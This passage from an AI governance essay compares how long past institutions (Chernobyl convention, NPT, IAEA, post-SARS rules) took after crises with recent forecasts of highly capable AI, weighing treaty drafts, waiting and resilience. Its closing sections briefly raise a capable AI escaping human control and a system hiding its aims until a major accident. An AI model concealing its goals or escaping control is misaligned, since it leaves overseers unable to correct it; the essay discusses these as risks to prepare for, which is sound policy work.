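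Chatham House's model for a ready-made treaty is an American draft on phasing out hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases, written years before countries agreed to the Kigali Amendment in 2016. The reporting convention adopted after Chernobyl is an even better example. But having a draft does not guarantee a fast agreement, as the IAEA's model agreements of 1967 showed.

Chatham House says states must agree on the main obligations, and in general terms on enforcement, when they write the first draft, but it also says drafting is easier because they can put off hard questions about enforcement, cost and sovereignty. WHO's members put off the hardest part of the Pandemic Agreement, and that part is still holding up the whole treaty. A ready draft will save a lot of time on subjects where governments already mostly agree, but less on others.

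### Wait for clearer evidence

The case for waiting is that early in a technology's life, nobody knows what harm it will do. This is one half of a dilemma that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The other half is that by the time the harm is clear, companies, customers and armies depend on the technology, and it has become hard to change.

Chesterman gives an example of each mistake. The United States fell behind in stem-cell research after restricting it in 2001, while governments let social media grow for two decades and are now struggling with the harm. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct later. That advice would support an AI law that expires unless legislators renew it, but it conflicts with making institutions hard to abolish to protect them from neglect.

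The weapons cases mostly count against waiting. When the UN began debating international control of nuclear weapons, hardly any existed, but little more than a decade later there were thousands. Governments have become less willing to limit autonomous weapons as they have become better able to use them. In both cases people learned more about the danger, but the governments that had to agree also had more to give up. Waiting worked better for cholera, where germ theory eventually made agreement easier, but it took about sixty years.

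### Rely on general resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society but think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators reform them. They expect capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely on controlling them. They favour many kinds of defence and call resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected.

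They also doubt many forecasts of rapid AI self-improvement, because most of the tests behind those forecasts use tasks with answers that are easy to check. When they first tested AI agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. They still take rapid self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests with newer models.

Resilience has a great advantage in timing because it needs no treaty. Fidler thought that domestic sanitary reform did more against disease in many Western countries than the cholera conventions. The American evidence that disaster preparedness saves more than it costs also supports the case for resilience.

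But spending on resilience wins few votes and then tends to be cut, as the American preparedness grants were. There is little resilience to AI failures to build on. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American power, water and other essential services are adopting AI faster than anyone can protect them from its risks. Resilience would also do little good against a system that people could no longer control.

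### Past lags and the forecasts

On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gave some of the shortest forecasts of when highly capable AI will arrive. The forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Their main evidence is an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

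The table takes how long earlier institutions needed after a shock and counts the same time from the Hugging Face breach of July 2026.

| Institution | Time to adoption | Same time from July 2026 | Time to force or operation | Same time from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl reporting convention | 5 months | December 2026 | 3 years, for its emergency centre | 2029 |
| US–Soviet hotline | 8 months | March 2027 | 10 months | May 2027 |
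| US Atomic Energy Act and commission | 12 months | July 2027 | 17 months | December 2027 |
| Health regulations after SARS | 27 months | October 2028 | 51 months | October 2030 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3.7 years | Spring 2030 | 5.4 years | Late 2031 |
| Reactor safety convention | 8 years | 2034 | 10.5 years | Early 2037 |
| IAEA, counted from Hiroshima | 11 years | 2037 | 12 years | 2038 |

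If the forecasts are right, governments had about 17 months from the breach to the end of 2027, and nearly five have passed. There would still be time to set up an emergency channel between governments. There would also be time for the companies to set up their own inspectorate, since American nuclear companies founded INPO in the same year as the Three Mile Island accident. A national law could be passed in time, but a new agency would open only in the last weeks of 2027. A treaty that lets inspectors into other countries would not be ready in time.

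Governments adopted the convention on reporting nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl, but that understates how long it took to prepare. Its drafts came out of the response to Three Mile Island, an accident that happened seven and a half years before the convention was adopted. AI has no such drafts, and preparing them could take months or years. Oppenheimer and his colleagues wrote their plan for an international authority in about two months, while the IAEA's guidelines came five to six years after Three Mile Island. A group starting in January 2027 would finish in March at the first pace and in about 2032 at the second. If forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon are right, a few experts would therefore have to write the drafts without waiting for governments to agree on them.

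The forecasts may well be wrong, and they have moved a lot. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found measured progress at about 65 per cent of the pace in their earlier scenario (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). That slower pace pointed to a rapid takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. By April, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his estimate for automating coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). A forecast that moved this far within three months could also move back, although Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead hardly changed their views in August (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

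If the decisive systems arrive in mid-2029, governments would have three years from the breach. In that time they could adopt rules like those that followed SARS, though the rules would not yet be in force, and a reporting centre might have only just started working. If the systems arrive at the end of 2036, there would be time for a treaty like the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspections that came with it, but an agency that took as long to set up as the IAEA would still be too late.

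Even the November forecasts leave a 35–65 per cent chance that AI will not surpass top experts before 2028, so work on slower institutions could still be useful. A deliberate slowdown would make them more likely to be ready in time. Delaying the deadline by one year, from the end of 2027 to the end of 2028, would give countries enough time to adopt rules if they moved as quickly as they did after SARS. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

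### The disaster has to be survivable

Waiting for a crisis works only if people can still act afterwards. Every crisis behind the institutions in the table left governments in place. Even COVID-19 killed only about one person in 280, counting all excess deaths. A disaster that left nobody to build institutions could not appear in any history of them, so the record makes learning from disaster look safer than it is.

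This matters if a very capable AI system could permanently escape human control. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues think that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher share their goals, and that using a misaligned one to improve AI further would be extremely dangerous. Chatham House includes loss of control among the crises that could make new rules possible, but the rules would help only if people regained control.

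Defenders of preparation can reasonably reply that smaller accidents will probably come first, as the July breach did, and that drafts would be just as useful after one of those. But people often find near misses reassuring, and the false nuclear alarms of 1979 and 1980 led to almost no new institutions. A system that hid its aims might also cause a major accident without a smaller one first.

Nuclear war is the best precedent for a danger that governments had to deal with before it happened. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty without having fought a nuclear war. But they had seen what two bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and their leaders had been through the Cuban missile crisis.
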